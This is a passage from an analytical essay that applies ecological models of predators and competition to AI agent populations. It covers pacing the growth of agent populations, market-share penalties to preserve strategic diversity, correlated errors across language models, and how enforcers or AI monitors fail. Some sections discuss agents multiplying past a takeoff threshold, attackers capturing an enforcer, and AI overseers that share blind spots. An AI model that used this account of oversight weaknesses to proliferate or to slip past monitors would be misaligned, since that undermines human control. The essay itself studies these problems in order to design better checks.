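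This basic model assumes that μ is constant. Crawley and Tanaka mention that μ could instead rise with N, because larger populations are easier to detect. That would be a density-dependent check, and the strength it needs to prevent growth can be calculated from the equation. Suppose κ is 1 and the loss rate starts at 20 percent. If every 1,000 agents add one percentage point to the loss rate, a population that starts above about 570 still grows, but it stops growing at about 7,400. Preventing growth altogether requires losses to exceed gains at every size, as they do if every 400 agents add a point.

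There is little evidence on how large those benefits are. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents writing exploits for known software flaws, and got values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. Each value is based on three data points, and the agents were not trying to deploy more agents. Crowding can also limit growth. In a version of the model where extra agents eventually get in each other's way, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow.

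Strategies that compete for users can benefit from being common too. Firms that use the same bargaining agent can share tools, and its supplier can learn from more negotiations. Suppose these benefits add 0.3 times a strategy's share to its payoff. A then nets 1.0 + 0.3x − kx, so the benefits cancel part of the penalty, and B survives only if k is greater than 0.5 instead of 0.2. Holding A at 70 percent now requires a k of 0.8. It also lowers the average payoff before penalties from 1.30 to about 1.11, roughly three times the loss in the original example, because dividing the population gives up some of the shared benefits.

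An enforcer could reduce the benefit instead of raising the penalty. If suppliers had to pool their negotiation data and support the same tools, users of A and B would gain equally, and the original penalty of 0.5 would be enough.

### Strategies that spread overnight

An invading species usually starts with a few individuals, so its enemies have time to multiply along with it. But a company can launch thousands of agents at once or retrain every copy of a model in one update. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents simultaneously on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks covered groups of at most 16. A launch of 10,000 agents would also skip the stage at which a small population can die out.

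Speed is mainly a problem for enforcers that have to grow or learn. If attacks on a new strategy start at a hundredth of their full strength and double every month, they take between six and seven months to reach it. By then, the alternatives may have no users left. A penalty calculated from market share avoids this delay if the figures are up to date. But if the penalty changes daily and agents can also switch daily, they may all move from one strategy to another at the same time, as copies of GPT-5.4 mini did when they chose between two roads.

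Copying also makes some losses reversible. An extinct mussel predator can't be brought back, but a supplier can store an old bargaining agent as a file and restore it exactly. An enforcer could keep an archive of old agents and give a few firms a reason to run them, so that others could copy them again. The agents' tools and data would also need upkeep, or the restored agents would work worse than before.

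Another remedy is to slow the launch. Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which a laboratory increases the number of agents in steps in a controlled environment and measures how their abilities grow at each step. The laboratory would repeat the tests for every new model, because a more capable model has a lower threshold for takeoff. A market regulator could similarly limit how fast one supplier's share rises. That would give attackers time to find weaknesses while other strategies were still in use, but it would also delay real improvements.

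### The ecosystems that failed

The ecosystems we can study are the ones that lasted. If a thousand communities each acquired a new predator and 950 of them lost most of their species, a biologist who arrived a century later might study only the other 50 and conclude that predators preserve diversity. Long-lived ecosystems therefore show that a balance is possible, but not how often one forms.

Some failures happened recently enough for people to record them. After the brown tree snake reached Guam in the mid-twentieth century, it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The snake could live on lizards and other prey, so its numbers did not fall as the birds became rare. In Lake Victoria, hundreds of cichlid species declined or vanished after people introduced the Nile perch, though pollution probably contributed. In both cases, predation did not decrease enough when the prey became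 scarce.

Two competitors can coexist under a shared predator if the stronger competitor is also the less defended. Surviving pairs tend to show this trade-off because of the same selection: where two competitors were equally vulnerable, the weaker one has often disappeared already. New AI agents have not gone through this selection, so the bargaining agent that earns the most may also be the hardest to exploit, in which case attacks will not hold it back.

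Experiments that assemble new communities avoid much of this bias because researchers also see the failures, such as the near-extinction of the former leader in Alseth and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can do the same with AI agents at much lower cost by testing a proposed check on thousands of different starting populations and reporting how many collapse. The main doubt is whether the simulated agents behave like those in a real market.

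### Which diversity to protect

Someone designing a density-dependent check for AI agents has to decide whether a diverse population is better than a uniform one. An ecologist can describe a shore without making that judgment, because natural selection has no goal. Even how diverse a shore is depends on whether one counts the species that occupy the rock or the 300 that live in a mussel bed.

A rule that protects rare strategies can also protect fraudulent ones. Suppose B earns its 0.8 by forging delivery receipts. The penalty that holds A at 70 percent then keeps 30 percent of agents forging receipts. Such a penalty can also undermine cooperation. In one of Zúñiga Bolívar's tests of Chinese models, an aggressive agent among cooperative ones earned at most about 0.5 points a round less than they did. Penalizing the common type by slightly more than that would let aggression spread there.

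One solution is to ban harmful strategies first and protect variety among the rest. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two firms choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can pay for a strong model or use a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that checks market prices and improves its bargaining position. Without a ban, both choose cheap models and the second firm uses the tool, for a total payoff of 7.80. If the platform forbids the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47. The second firm's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so even a ban that helps overall can have opponents. A ban also works only if the platform controls which tools agents can use and can recognise the harmful ones.

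Some strategies are common because they are useful to share. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two firms choose whether their agents communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. They earn 8 in total if they choose the same format and lose 4 if they choose different ones. Penalizing the more common format would only do harm. So would penalizing a safety feature that every agent should have, such as refusing to pay an unverified invoice.

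A designer also has to choose how much accuracy to give up for variety. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a platform that knows what users want and privately recommends a setting to each supplier. It adds random differences that cancel out across suppliers, so the settings vary. With N suppliers and a weight of ρ on diversity, the average recommendation follows what the platform knows by a factor of

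1/(2ρ) + 1/(2N)

With two suppliers, that is 75 percent at a weight of 1 and 50 percent at a weight of 2. Somebody has to choose the weight, because the formula only gives the result of each one.

#### How alike are the models?

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four variations of the prompt. It looked for people whom every model would reject, since they would have no alternative if employers or lenders relied on these models. Such cases were rare, although the models were similar. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the prompt changed. The paper concludes that the models fall between a monoculture and a wide variety.

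Forecasting results look more uniform. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of 568 questions, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It reports 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for correlated forecasters, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may differ.

The baseline determines how much of this similarity is surprising. Suppose two unconnected models both answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If every question were equally hard, they would both be right or both be wrong 68 percent of the time. But if half the questions are so easy that both always succeed, and each model answers 60 percent of the rest correctly, the figure is 76 percent. An analyst who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra 8 points for a connection between the models.

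*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) corrected for difficulty in two large sets of results from the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, one covering 72 models and the other 451. Most of the apparent similarity then shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

The correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, because the method treated any question that they all failed as a hard question. The similarity emerged when the analysis included other companies' models. In this larger set, models also formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their skills. An enforcer that penalises similar behaviour therefore needs a varied set of agents for comparison, which would be hardest to find in a market that had already become uniform.

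#### When uniformity does harm

The usual warnings against uniformity come from farming and forestry. In the eighteenth century, German foresters planted timber trees in regular rows. *Culture in the Code* (2026) recounts that production rose and other countries copied the method before the forests began to die. The gains came long before the losses, so a short trial would have favoured uniformity.

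In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that such analogies do not settle the matter for algorithms. If every employer ranks applicants with the same program, the first employer's runner-up can still get the second job. When the number of jobs is fixed, using one program instead of several may change who misses out, but not how many people do. A single program may also be easier to check for discrimination.

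The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a uniform population stops exploring. Suppose people choose whichever of two options has the better record. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it and never learn of the mistake. Separate groups that keep their own records are less likely to all abandon it. If each of five groups had a 20 percent chance of giving up on the better option, and their luck were independent, all five would give up on it only 0.03 percent of the time. In simulations with 1,000 successive choices, populations that shared all their information identified the better option less reliably than divided ones.

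Exploration may need only a few users of each alternative, but limiting the damage from an exploit requires users to be spread much more evenly across agents. If exploration is the aim, a regulator could pay a few firms to keep testing other bargaining agents without restricting the most widely used one.

Markets also create some pressure towards variety. When every employer relies on the same program, an employer with new information can hire good applicants whom the program overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result by Kleinberg and colleagues that if firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, total welfare is at least half of the best possible. That guarantee is weak, and it applies to the quality of hires, not exposure to attack.

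Uniform advice can do lasting harm when the parts of a problem depend on each other. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated 100 research teams that each made 20 yes-or-no decisions about method. An AI system could advise on ten of these decisions, and it always recommended the choices of the most successful team. In each round, a team could copy a successful neighbour, ask the AI or try its own change. Teams kept only the changes that improved their results.

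On average, the advice reduced diversity by 25 percent during the search. It still improved the final results when the ten decisions were only loosely connected to the other ten and teams asked for advice only moderately often. When the two halves were closely connected, the advice helped little, and frequent use did harm. A choice that worked for the leading team often failed elsewhere, and each failed attempt used up a round. Teams with broad expertise had the most to lose. They often gained early, then settled too soon on a mediocre method.

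Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. The first recommended the choices of a random team from the top tenth, and it helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. The second recommended the best single change for each team. It helped in a wider range of conditions and, at lower rates of use, preserved diversity or slightly increased it. Both results depend on generous assumptions, since teams immediately recognised bad advice and the second system predicted the outcome of each change without error.

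The simulation suggests that variety helps most when different strategies suit different users. A penalty on market share can encourage this kind of variety even if no one knows which strategy suits which user, because the firms that gain least from the popular agent have the most reason to leave it. The loss from keeping several strategies would then be smaller than in the example with A and B, where every user of B would have earned more with A.

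### When the enforcer fails

Mussels did not take over most shores when disease killed the starfish, but a market that lost its only enforcer might collapse to one strategy. If the penalty in the worked example stopped while B held 30 percent of the population, B would fall to 1 percent in about 19 units of time. In a population of a thousand, B would then have ten users, and all of them could easily leave by chance before the penalty returned.

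An enforcer can also do damage while it is working. It could penalise a rare strategy because its figures are wrong, and an attacker who took control of it could suppress every rival of a chosen agent. The leader could capture it by giving it a stake in the leader's success. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention sometimes causes more harm than it prevents, and recommend developing tests for when it is needed. They also note that decentralised systems often have no authority that can impose payments.

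The loss of one virus frees only its own host, which is a reason to use many enforcers for AI agents too. But several AI enforcers running on the same model would not give this protection. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* lists ineffective mutual oversight among the risks of similar agents. In the study by Begin and colleagues, the ten-agent prediction market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 percent of the time.

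Voting cannot remove a mistake that all the voters share. Suppose a group of enforcers all misjudge the same 10 percent of cases, and each independently misjudges 10 percent of the rest. One enforcer is wrong 19 percent of the time and a majority of three about 12.5 percent, but no number of enforcers gets below 10 percent. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) prove that shared errors create such a floor in a more general model. They also analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on yes-or-no screening tasks, and predicted the committees' losses much better when they allowed for shared errors. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), varying the prompts does not remove the floor either, because part of the error comes from the model itself.

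Enforcers therefore need to work in different ways. A simple program could charge a fee based on market share, independent researchers could search for exploits, and human auditors could review a sample of decisions. A flaw in one language model would not disable all three. They could still fail together if they relied on the same market figures, so at least one should collect its own.
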